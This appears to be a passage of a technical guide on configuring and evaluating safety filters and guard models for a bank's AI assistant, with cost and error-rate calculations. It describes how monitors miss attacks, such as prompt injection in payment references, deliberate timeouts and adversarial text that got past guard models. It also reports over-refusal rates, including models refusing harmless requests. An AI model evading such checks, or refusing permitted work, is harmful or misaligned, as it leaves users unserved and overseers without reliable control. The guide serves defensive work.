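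It also tends to react early. Of the unsafe answers it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. This figure excludes the answers it missed and comes from safety benchmarks, where the harm often starts immediately. An answer that begins with a correct account balance and ends by recommending a fund would probably take longer to flag.

Early detection is worth less if the guardrail also interrupts good answers. The developers ran six versions of *PGuard* on two collections of harmless text:

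| Harmless text | Queries intercepted | Responses intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, instructions for training models | 0.24–0.56% | 0.14–0.24% |
| WildChat, real conversations with chatbots | 7.04–9.55% | 4.43–5.44% |
| Average of the two | 3.69–5.05% | 2.32–2.80% |

The rates behind the averages differ widely. With 100,000 answers a day, the bank would interrupt about 140 at the lowest response rate and 5,440 at the highest. Its customers ask about a narrower range of subjects than WildChat's users, so its figure may be closer to the low end, but the bank can find out only by running the guardrail on its own traffic in observe-only mode.

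Frequent scoring gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm, because one high score is enough to stop the answer. The bank could require two high scores in a row. This might lose few detections, because with one design of *PGuard*, which keeps a running summary of earlier tokens, over 95% of flagged answers stayed above a score of 0.5 for at least 20 consecutive tokens. The bank can't use *PGuard* with a rented model unless the provider installs it, so its realistic choice is to buffer answers that use account data or mention investments, and stream the rest.

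### What a second check is worth

Suppose the bank runs two checks that each miss 20% of harmful messages, and blocks a message if either one flags it. If the checks fail independently, the second misses 20% of what the first missed, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Of the bank's 100 harmful messages a day, 4 would get through instead of the 20 that would get through with one check.

False alarms add up instead. If each check flags 1% of harmless messages, the share that passes both is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the pair flags 1.99%. That is about 1,988 of the bank's 99,900 harmless messages, compared with 999 for one check. (If the bank blocked only what both checks flagged, it would have fewer false alarms and more misses.)

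*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that everyone recommends layers of protection but nobody calculates how much protection a layer adds. It also states that miss rates multiply only if the layers fail independently, which the 4% assumes. Detectors often fail on the same messages. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) traces the problem back to an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programs that people had written separately failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Guard models trained on similar examples are likely to miss the same messages for the same reason.

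The effect is easy to calculate for two checks with the same miss rate, *m*:

share missed by both = *m*² + φ × *m*(1 − *m*)

φ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always miss the same messages. Yang measured it on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a good check should block. The checks were a set of 174 fixed rules and four language-model judges. When Yang counted only outright blocks as catches, the median correlation between two judges was 0.43. With that correlation, the bank's two checks would together miss 0.04 + 0.43 × 0.16, or about 11%, instead of 4%. Correlated false alarms would also overlap, so the total false-alarm rate would be between 1% and 1.99%.

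Two kinds of check worked better together than two of the same kind. Counting an escalation to a human as a catch, Yang found:

| Pair | Missed alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Using a second judge from another company did not reliably help. In a later test, the mistakes of a judge from a third vendor overlapped with the other judges' mistakes about as much as theirs overlapped with each other. Fixed rules help only where someone has written a suitable rule. On a set of cloud-computing actions that the rules did not target, they missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could avoid triggering them.

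This is a reason for the bank to combine a guard model with a different kind of check, such as a payment limit, rather than add a second guard model. The bank should also count only the checks that receive the relevant text as protection against an attack. An input filter and an output filter provide only one layer against instructions hidden in a document, because the input filter does not receive the document.

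### When a check does not respond

If a check times out or its server is down, the software can either fail open, which means letting the request through, or fail closed, which means stopping it. Version 0.28.0 of Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* offers both settings for Model Armor, Google's filtering service, and fails closed by default.

Suppose the bank's input check fails to respond to one message in a thousand. Failing closed turns away 100 customers a day, almost all of them harmless. Failing open lets those 100 messages through unchecked, but at the bank's base rate only one harmful message would be among them every ten days. Failing closed also turns away more customers as the number of checks grows. If six live checks each failed at this rate independently, and every message needed all six, the bank would turn away about 600 customers a day.

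This calculation makes failing open look better than it is, because it assumes that failures happen at random. An attacker may be able to cause a timeout deliberately, for instance by sending a very long message. The average also gives all harms equal weight, although the bank has classed some as irreversible.

The bank should therefore decide separately for each position and action what happens when a check fails. If the input check times out, the message can usually continue, as long as the tool and output checks are working. If the check on a payment times out, the payment should wait. If the output check fails on an answer about fees, the software can fall back on a simple phrase list, but an answer that contains an address should not go out unchecked. When the software withholds an answer, it should show the customer a fixed message with a phone number, and emergency contacts if the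 conversation concerns suicide, because a blank error could itself do harm.

The bank also has to know when a check has failed. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a company that makes testing tools, warns that Google's Vertex AI service can skip Model Armor and continue when the filter is unavailable. An unblocked answer may therefore never have gone through the filter. If the bank's log records only "blocked" and "not blocked", an outage will look like a day when nothing needed blocking. The log needs a third entry for "not checked", with an alert when that number rises.

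## Setting the filters that hosted services provide

Companies that rent a model from a large cloud provider can usually rent filters with it. These cover common harms such as hate speech and take only a few menu choices to switch on. The menus look alike, but "High" can mean a strict filter on one service and a lenient one on another, so copying the setting across may weaken the filtering.

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for renting models, and Bedrock Guardrails is its set of filters. Microsoft Foundry is Microsoft's equivalent of Bedrock. Google rents out its Gemini models through the Gemini API, for developers, and through a cloud platform for companies, formerly Vertex AI. The two have different filters. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a stand-alone classifier that companies can send any text to. Vendors often change their settings and most of their documentation is undated, so the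 settings below are as of late 2026 unless otherwise dated.

| Service | Harm categories | What the filter can do | Default | What the customer cannot switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct, prompt attacks | Block, or detect without acting | No filter until the customer creates a guardrail | AWS's own abuse detection |
| Foundry | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | Block, or (for models only) annotate without blocking | Medium | The four harm filters, unless Microsoft approves |
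| Gemini API | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous content, jailbreaks | Block | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Protection against core harms, such as danger to children |
| Google's cloud platform | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous content | Block, or return scores without blocking | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data |
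| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 13 categories | Return flags and scores | Runs only when the customer calls it | Nothing in the endpoint itself |

The services' filter categories differ in ways that matter to the bank. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* includes defrauding people in Bedrock's misconduct category, so that category could catch the scam letters in the bank's register. But Bedrock has no category for self-harm, which the bank's top-ranked harm involves. Foundry has a category for self-harm but none for fraud. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* puts both self-harm and illegal services under dangerous content. OpenAI's *Moderation* lists two categories for advice on committing illicit acts, one of them for advice that refers to violence or obtaining a weapon. It also lists three for self-harm, including one for people who express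 an intention to hurt themselves.

None of the services has a ready-made category for investment advice. Bedrock comes closest with denied topics, which customers describe in their own words. AWS's *Create your guardrail* also lists word filters, private-data filters and checks for unsupported answers. Foundry has yes-or-no checks for prompt attacks, for instructions hidden in documents and for copyrighted text or code.

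### What the menus leave out

Customers cannot turn off some checks. Google's cloud platform always blocks answers that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as financial account numbers and national IDs. A bank may want its assistant to tell customers their own account numbers, so it should test whether the platform allows this before committing to the service.

On Bedrock, the fixed checks affect confidentiality. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and that people may review what a classifier flags. Customers eligible for one AWS programme are exempt until the end of 2026. A model can also refuse a request because of its own training. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* lists these separate layers for customers who have received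 that message. The bank needs to find out which layer stopped a request, because loosening its own guardrail won't change the others.

Foundry's customers can adjust the four harm filters but need approval to switch them off. Microsoft accepts applications only from "managed customers", and no new company can currently become one. However, Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes a simple switch that disables filtering for certain models in its older portal. An auditor therefore can't assume that every model on Foundry has its filters on.

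A filter can also be on without checking the text that matters. With two of Bedrock's methods for calling a model, the prompt-attack filter checks only text that the bank's software has tagged as user input. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that if there are no tags, the filter catches no prompt attacks. The tags keep the filter from flagging the bank's own instructions, because a system prompt ("You are a banking assistant") looks very much like an attack ("You are a chemistry expert").

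Foundry similarly looks for hidden instructions only in text that the software has marked as a document. Microsoft says Foundry's harm filters check only the latest user message by default, so they would not assess a scam letter that a customer requests one paragraph at a time. OpenAI's endpoint can return an error instead of scores. If the bank's software treats a missing score as zero, it will let the message through unchecked.

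### What each setting measures

The levels on these menus measure different things. Bedrock's configured guardrails filter by confidence, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The Gemini API also filters by confidence, under the name "probability", while Foundry filters by severity.

Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences, one about a robot punching the speaker and one about a robot slashing them. The filter might give the first sentence a higher probability of being unsafe, although many readers would consider the second worse. A filter that uses probability alone could then block the milder sentence and allow the more serious one.

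The bank will receive messages like "You useless idiots", which is certainly an insult but does little harm, and "I know where your branch manager parks", which may be an innocent remark or a serious threat. A lenient filter based on confidence would probably block the first and allow the second, while a lenient filter based on severity would allow the first and might block the second. Severity is closer to what the bank cares about, but a severity level doesn't indicate how likely the classifier is to be wrong.

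Google's cloud platform can use both scores. Under its default method, it blocks an answer if either the probability or the severity reaches the threshold. Google's *Safety and content filters* shows a response with these ratings:

| Category | Probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | High (0.95) | Medium (0.43) |
| Hate speech | Negligible (0.11) | Low (0.28) |

At the strictest setting, the default method would block this response for both hate speech and dangerous content, because the hate-speech severity is low rather than negligible. The platform's web console, where staff are likely to try out settings, uses probability alone and would not block the response for hate speech. The live service may therefore block a response that the console allows at the same setting.

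Another of Google's examples shows a drawback of strict settings. A developer tells the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The strictest setting blocks the answer as harassment, although Google defines harassment as abuse of another individual. Both scores are medium, so the middle setting would block it too.

Bedrock now has two guardrail interfaces. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), published in June, introduced one that returns numerical severity and confidence scores and lets the customer decide what to do with them. This interface scores prompt attacks by severity, according to AWS's *GuardrailChecksPromptAttackResultEntry*, whereas a configured guardrail filters them by confidence. If the bank moves from one interface to the other, it will have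 to choose its thresholds again.

### Which way each setting runs

In Bedrock, the levels set how strong the filter is, so a higher level blocks more. In Foundry and at Google, they set how severe or how probable the harm must be before the filter acts, so a higher threshold blocks less.

| Service | What it measures | Strictest | Middle | Most lenient | No blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock (configured guardrail) | Confidence | High | Medium | Low | None |
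| Foundry | Severity | Low | Medium | High | Off, with approval |
| Gemini API | Probability | block_low_and_above | block_medium_and_above | block_only_high | off |
| Google's cloud platform (default method) | Probability or severity | BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE | BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE | BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH | OFF or BLOCK_NONE |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Confidence | Customer acts on low scores | Customer acts on medium scores | Customer acts only on high scores | Customer ignores the scores |

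Microsoft's overview of guardrails labels the Low setting "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", which is the wrong way round. According to the same overview, Low flags content "at low severity and above", while High flags only the most severe content. Another Microsoft page confirms that the settings work this way by stating that the medium default filters content of medium and high severity.

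The mistake also affects Microsoft's advice to start restrictive by choosing "higher severity thresholds" and then adjust downward. A bank that followed this literally would launch with the most lenient setting and become stricter whenever it meant to loosen the filter. To check which way the settings work, the bank can submit Microsoft's example of low-severity hate, "I hate you! You are so stupid." A filter set to Low should block it, and one set to High should let it through. The bank's written policy should record which content each filter blocks as well as the name of the setting.

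Strict settings are not always safer for customers. Microsoft classes a plea for help as low-severity self-harm content, and gives the example of a bereaved person who asks for advice about thoughts of hurting themselves. The default setting lets this message through, but the strictest setting would block it and return an error instead of an answer.

### What the defaults assume

The vendors differ in how much filtering they start with. Microsoft says text models on Foundry start with all four harm filters at medium for both prompts and answers, plus checks for jailbreaks and copyrighted material. Once a customer creates a guardrail, the suggested settings in Bedrock's console are medium for the five harm categories and high for prompt attacks. The Bedrock values come from *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, a page by Turbot, a separate company whose product can enforce them.

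Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, saying that the models are inherently safe and that their default behaviour covers most uses. The bank should still set each level explicitly, because a code note in Google's documentation for the cloud platform still gives medium as the default. The platform has two settings that block nothing, OFF and BLOCK_NONE. Only BLOCK_NONE returns scores, which let the bank see what a filter would have caught, but Google restricts who can use it.

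How far a company can rely on a model's training is something that researchers can measure. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, published in May, audited 21 models whose weights are public. They counted how often each model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. These are some of the results on OR-Bench, a test that includes many harmless requests that sound harmful:

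| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Gemma-2-9B (Google) | 7.88% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all the models, the correlation between the two rates was almost zero (−0.032). Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still complied with more than one in ten harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B rarely made either error. The bank therefore can't treat customer complaints that a model refuses too much as evidence that the model is safe. Some refusals had little to do with harm. For example, Llama-2 would not explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

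However, the near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata. Without that model, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.4, so the models that refused more harmless requests tended to comply with fewer harmful ones, though there were many exceptions. Either way, the bank should measure both errors on the model it intends to use.

The audit does not show that Google's default is unsafe. It included no Gemini models, and most of the models it tested were small and are now old. Gemma, the only Google model tested, complied with none of the harmful requests, which gives Google's position some support. All the tests were in English, and the two language models that judged the answers often gave different verdicts on harm. Across models, their estimates of refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their estimates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B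 complied with 0.11% of harmful requests according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other.

Al Hasan and Biswas also found that models from the same family behaved similarly across versions. An upgrade is therefore less likely to change a model's behaviour unexpectedly, but it still could, and the filters may change too. Google does not update the cloud platform's adjustable filters for a model that it has already released, but a new model may come with new ones. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that customers who rely on its scores may have to recalibrate their policies. The bank should repeat its tests whenever the model or the filters change.

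### When an agent's guardrail replaces the model's

In Foundry, a company can attach one guardrail to a model and another to an agent, which is a model combined with instructions and tools. The bank's assistant is an agent. If both guardrails are set, the agent's fully replaces the model's, so the model's settings don't apply to the assistant even where they are stricter.

In an example from Microsoft, a model has violence detection set to High for user input and output. An agent that uses this model has violence detection set to Low for both, and none for its tools.

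| Text | Model's setting | Agent's setting | Setting that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | High | Low | Low |
| Tool call | Not available for models | None | No check |
| Tool response | Not available for models | None | No check |
| Final answer | High | Low | Low |

The agent's guardrail is stricter than the one it replaced, although Microsoft's reversed labels make it look more lenient. It is stricter because Low also flags mild content. Microsoft classes personal experiences of violence as low severity, so the agent might block a customer who writes that a mugger hit them and took their card. The model's own setting would have let that message through.

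The opposite arrangement is more dangerous. If the bank's security team sets the model to Low and a product team later gives the agent a guardrail at High, the security team's setting no longer affects the assistant, even though it still appears in the model's configuration. An agent inherits the model's guardrail only if it has none of its own. A request can also name a different guardrail, which overrides the model deployment's setting for that call, so the bank's log should record which guardrail applied to each message.

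The tool rows in the table matter even if the two guardrails have identical harm settings. If a fraudster hides an instruction in a payment reference, the agent reads it unchecked in the transaction list unless the bank adds a control for tool responses. Microsoft estimates that each check adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. A disputed payment that needs two tool calls would require four extra checks, which would add about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds if they run one after another. Guardrails for agents are still in preview, and they can only block, so the bank cannot first run them in observe-only mode as it could with a model's guardrail.

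### Settings for the bank's assistant

Suppose the bank rents its model through Bedrock. A reasonable starting configuration would be:

| Filter | Customer's messages | Assistant's answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Medium, detect only | High, block | Customers may quote abuse that they want to report |
| Insults | Medium, detect only | High, block | Angry customers still need help |
| Sexual | Medium, detect only | High, block | Victims of sexual blackmail may contact the bank |
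| Violence | Medium, detect only | Medium, block | Customers report robberies and threats |
| Misconduct | Medium, detect only | Medium, block | Customers ask how scams work, and good answers describe them |
| Prompt attacks | High, block | Not applicable | An attack could reach the tools |
| Denied topic: personalised investment advice | Not checked | Block | The bank's rule covers only what the assistant says |

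The bank filters the assistant's answers more strictly than customers' messages. Its lenient message filters mean that it pays to answer some abusive messages, but at its base rate it receives only about 100 harmful messages a day. The bank sets two answer filters to Medium so that the assistant can still give fraud warnings, which mention crimes and threats. The High setting for prompt attacks is the most likely to annoy customers, because it blocks messages even when the classifier has low confidence that they are attacks. If it blocked 1% of harmless messages, or about 1,000 a day, the bank should try Medium.

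The word "None" has two meanings in these settings. In AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, a strength of NONE is the lowest filter level, which lets everything through, while an action of NONE leaves the filter running and returns what it detects. The five "detect only" entries therefore need a strength of MEDIUM and an action of NONE.

For the denied topic, the bank could write: "Recommending or discouraging buying, selling, keeping or switching an investment on the basis of the customer's own age, savings, income, holdings or plans." This fits within the 200-character limit of Bedrock's Classic tier but leaves little room for the bank's definitions. The Standard tier allows 1,000, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*. The bank should test the wording on the examples in its written rule, such as the answer that recommends the Growth Fund.

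The Standard tier is also the better choice for customers who don't write in English. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) reports that Standard supports up to 60 languages and handles typing errors better, while the Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish. To use Standard, the bank must allow AWS to process messages in other regions, so its lawyers need to check where customers' data may go.

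The strict filters on answers could withhold a customer's own transaction list if a former partner has written abuse in a payment reference. The bank can avoid this by having its software display the list directly instead of through the model's answer. Blocked text also appears in plain form in Bedrock's logs if the bank has turned them on. AWS suggests turning the logs off where that is a problem, but the bank needs records for investigations, so it would do better to restrict who can read them.

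Bedrock has no self-harm category, so the table doesn't cover the harm at the top of the bank's register. The bank could send each message to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which is free, and use the score for self-harm intent to decide when to direct a customer to trained staff. But it would then be sharing customers' most sensitive messages with a second company. To avoid that, it needs a detector it can run itself.

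## Choosing a detector when the built-in filters do not cover the policy

Bedrock's filters do not cover self-harm and hold only a shortened version of the bank's investment advice rule. To close these gaps, the bank can write a detector, train one or run one that somebody else has published. The main kinds differ in what they need and in how much work a change of policy causes:

| Detector | What it needs | When the policy changes |
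|---|---|---|
| Word list or pattern | Someone to write the entries | Edit the entries |
| Small trained classifier | Hundreds or thousands of labelled examples | Label new examples and retrain |
| Guard model with fixed categories | A server with a graphics processor | Retrain it or wait for a new version |
| Model that reads a written policy | A more powerful server and a clear policy | Edit the policy |
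| Probe | Access to the main model's internal numbers, and labelled examples | Label new examples and retrain |

Each detector in the table costs more to run than the one above it, except the probe in the last row, which costs almost nothing. However, only the company that runs the main model can use a probe.

### Word lists and patterns

A word list flags any message that contains one of its entries, and a pattern flags text in a certain form, such as 16 digits in a row. Both take almost no time and always give the same result on the same text. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such rules work well on clear-cut cases but poorly on satire, coded language and fine distinctions. The bank's investment rule depends on a fine distinction. The word "fund" appears in a permitted answer ("Your fund fell by 4% last year") and in a forbidden one ("Our Growth Fund would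 be a good home for it"), so a list that includes "fund" to block the second also blocks the first.

A fixed rule is still worth trying first. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, concludes that simple fixed checks can enforce many of the requirements that are specific enough to verify, without making the agents less useful. Using a model for such a requirement adds a risk of error for little benefit.

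### Small trained classifiers

A small classifier converts a message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses weights to turn those numbers into a probability that the message breaks the rule. It learns the weights from examples of messages that do and don't break the rule, but real violations are usually scarce.

In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) describe how they dealt with this at JPMorgan Chase. They needed one classifier to catch prompt injection in a search tool for financial reports, and another to catch off-topic questions to a chatbot about cash management. They took harmless queries from the logs and used a language model to generate the violations. A second model received a real query and a generated one, predicted which was real and output an explanation. An optimiser used the explanations to rewrite the first model's instructions so that the next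 batch looked more like real traffic. The two training sets contained only 1,000 and 500 queries.

Lakara and colleagues used them to train Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, and tested it on real queries that people had labelled:

| Detector | Prompt injection: macro F1 | Accuracy | Off-topic: macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, trained | 0.92 | 95% | 0.66 | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 with written instructions | 0.73 | 78% | 0.45 | 72% |
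| Gemma-3-1B, untrained | 0.45 | 80% | 0.44 | 77% |

Macro F1 averages the F1 for violations and the F1 for harmless queries. It is more informative than accuracy here because the untrained model's scores match those of a detector that flags nothing. Of the 200 off-topic test queries, 154 were harmless, so such a detector would be 77% accurate and would appear slightly better than the trained one by that measure.

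The comparison may understate GPT-5.2's performance, since another language model wrote its instructions and a person might have written better ones. Lakara and colleagues use "never give financial advice" as an example of a rule for a bank's chatbot, but they did not test it. A trained classifier typically fails on messages unlike its training examples, such as questions about a product the bank launched later.

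### Guard models with fixed categories

A guard model is built on a pretrained language model, so the bank can use it without any examples of its own. Meta established this approach in 2023 with Llama Guard, a language model trained on labelled conversations. It takes a list of harm categories and a conversation as input, and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" with the category violated. Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba released in 2025, works similarly but adds a middle label, "controversial".

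These models are convenient if their categories match the policy. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard custom rules from the DynaBench test. It kept applying its own categories and caught only 6 of 267 violations, though it raised no false alarms. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to follow supplied rules, caught 184 violations but also flagged 25 of 276 compliant conversations. Some DynaBench rules, such as a ban on emojis, are closer to style guidance, so a model trained to recognise harm had little chance of catching violations of them. The gap was narrower on rules for agents that use websites, where *LPG* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.60 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.78 for a guard model that reads the rules.

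### How 19 guardrails handled rules from many domains

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poly-Guard*, published in June 2025, ran a much broader test. They collected more than 150 policies from eight domains, including social media, finance and law, and used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules. Language models with little safety training then wrote examples that broke each rule, along with harmless counterparts on the same topic. A detector therefore could not score well just by recognising the topic. The test has more than 100,000 examples and covers 19 guardrails, some of them commercial. These are the shares of violations that seven of them caught:

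| Guardrail | Messaging platforms | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 81.6% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 85.1% | 77.1% | 86.2% |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 78.1% | 75.6% | 90.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 54.8% | 60.6% | 75.9% |
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | 27.9% | 53.0% | 79.7% |
| OpenAI's newer moderation model | 14.7% | 9.1% | 46.9% |
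| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 12.7% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Azure's filter scored zero because its four harm categories cover neither insider trading nor money laundering. A bank that relied on it for those rules would have had no protection. Missing categories do not explain all of the missed violations, however, because the social media rules cover hate speech and harassment, and Azure still caught few violations of the messaging rules.

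Newer and larger models were not always better. The first Llama Guard caught 13.5% of the finance violations, the second 82.8% and the fourth 60.6%. Granite Guardian's 3-billion-parameter version had a higher average F1 than its 5-billion-parameter version.

Detectors with similar scores can also differ greatly under attack. Kang and colleagues took violations that the five strongest models had all caught and added text designed to mislead the detector. In finance, WildGuard had caught 77.1% of the original violations and Granite Guardian 5B had caught 74.3%, but 3.6% of the altered messages got past WildGuard and 84.2% got past Granite Guardian 5B.

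Even the best finance result is weak evidence of how well a detector would apply the bank's investment rule, because the finance policies cover fraud, disinformation, insider trading and money laundering, not the difference between explaining a fund and recommending it.

### Models that read a written policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that companies can download and run themselves. The bank's software puts the policy in the system prompt and the content to check in the user message. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then writes a label in the format the policy specifies. If the bank edits the policy, the change applies from the next message.

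OpenAI recommends dividing the policy into instructions, definitions, criteria for what is forbidden and allowed, and short examples of borderline cases. Early testing suggests that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can handle about 10,000. Vague words such as "generally" cause confusion, and adding more policies to the same prompt lowers accuracy slightly.

OpenAI's technical report on the two models, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), gives the larger one, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, a score of 46.3% on a test with several policies at once, against 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5-thinking. The test is strict because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that running the model on everything is slow and expensive. Much of the delay in models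 of this kind comes from writing out the reasoning. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) built a guard model that reasons without writing text. It was about as accurate as the version that wrote its reasoning and 19.4 times as fast on single prompts.

The written reasoning helps reviewers, but OpenAI warns that it can include invented content that does not reflect the supplied policy. Customers can also try to give the detector instructions. OpenAI tested the models with user messages designed to make them break a rule in the system prompt. The larger model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. The test used the models as chatbots, not as labellers, but a labeller also receives the customer's text in the user message.

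A newer comparison examines how well such models apply complicated policies. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, published in June 2026, paired 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty. The simplest policies averaged 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest also used invented terminology. A detector succeeded only if it named exactly the rules that the conversation broke:

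| Detector | Simple rules, whole policy | With exceptions, whole policy | Simple rules, one at a time | With exceptions, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 46.5% | 42.3% |
| DynaGuard-8B | Not tested | Not tested | 6.5% | 0.0% |

A bank with one rule should expect better percentages than these, since each conversation broke about six rules on average. Still, the results change the conclusion from *Poly-Guard*. A company no longer has to retrain a model to cover an unusual rule, but it does have to present the rule in a form the model can apply. gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when it judged one rule at a time, partly because the software had already gathered the exceptions relevant to each rule.

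The detectors often reacted to a suspicious phrase regardless of who said it or whether the speaker was rejecting it. GPT-5.5 also refused to judge 7.9% of the cases when it had the whole policy, and a bank would have to treat those refusals like any other check that fails to respond.

A guard model that can read policies may not handle every kind of policy. When *UniGuard* (2026) added policies from one test's training set to its model's training, the model's score on that test rose from 64.78 to 70.26, but its scores on two other tests barely changed.

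### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal numbers, called activations, as OutGuard and *PGuard* do. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Because the main model has already computed the activations, a probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

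In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind has since deployed such probes. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Averaging a probe's scores over a long document can hide one harmful passage, so the researchers designed versions that use the highest-scoring passage instead. The probes also did poorly on unfamiliar jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

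The company has to retrain a probe when the policy changes or when it replaces the main model, because the new model's activations will differ. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), probes alone are less accurate than classifiers built from language models, so developers often pair the two.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a detector that needs little compute on every message and sends only the suspicious ones to a detector that needs more. Anthropic built one to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It calls the detectors Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and forbidden.

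In the version that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, a probe monitors every conversation while Claude answers. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the conversation goes to a classifier that Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The classifier reads each answer together with the question. An earlier test supports this choice, because testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt when one classifier read both as when one classifier read the question and another read the answer.

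Anthropic ran the cascade in observe-only mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. At those rates, the bank would send 5,500 of its 100,000 daily messages to the second stage and refuse 50. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so false alarms were at most 0.05% of traffic.

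Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their own implementation of the older design. Security was also better. Testers found only one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts.

The 3.5% overhead that Cunningham and colleagues report is relative to the compute used by the previous classifier system, not the compute needed to run Claude. Anthropic puts the addition to Claude's compute at about 1% if the new system ran on Claude Opus 4.0's traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers. These figures are consistent, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

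The expected cost per message of a cascade is:

cost = c₁ + p × c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second and p is the share of messages passed on. Suppose an answer costs 1p to generate. Anthropic has estimated that checking all of a model's traffic with a smaller model adds about 25%, so let c₂ be 0.25p. An earlier Anthropic cascade used a first classifier at about a third of the second one's cost and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. With these prices, the options cost:

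| Arrangement | Cost per message | Cost of 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier on everything | 0.25p | £250 |
| Smaller classifier first, passing on 10% | 0.083p + 0.10 × 0.25p = 0.108p | £108 |
| Probe first, passing on 5.5% | About 0p + 0.055 × 0.25p = 0.014p | £14 |

The last arrangement costs about an eighth as much as the second, which agrees with the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. In the second arrangement, the first stage accounts for most of the cost, so making the strong classifier cheaper would save little.

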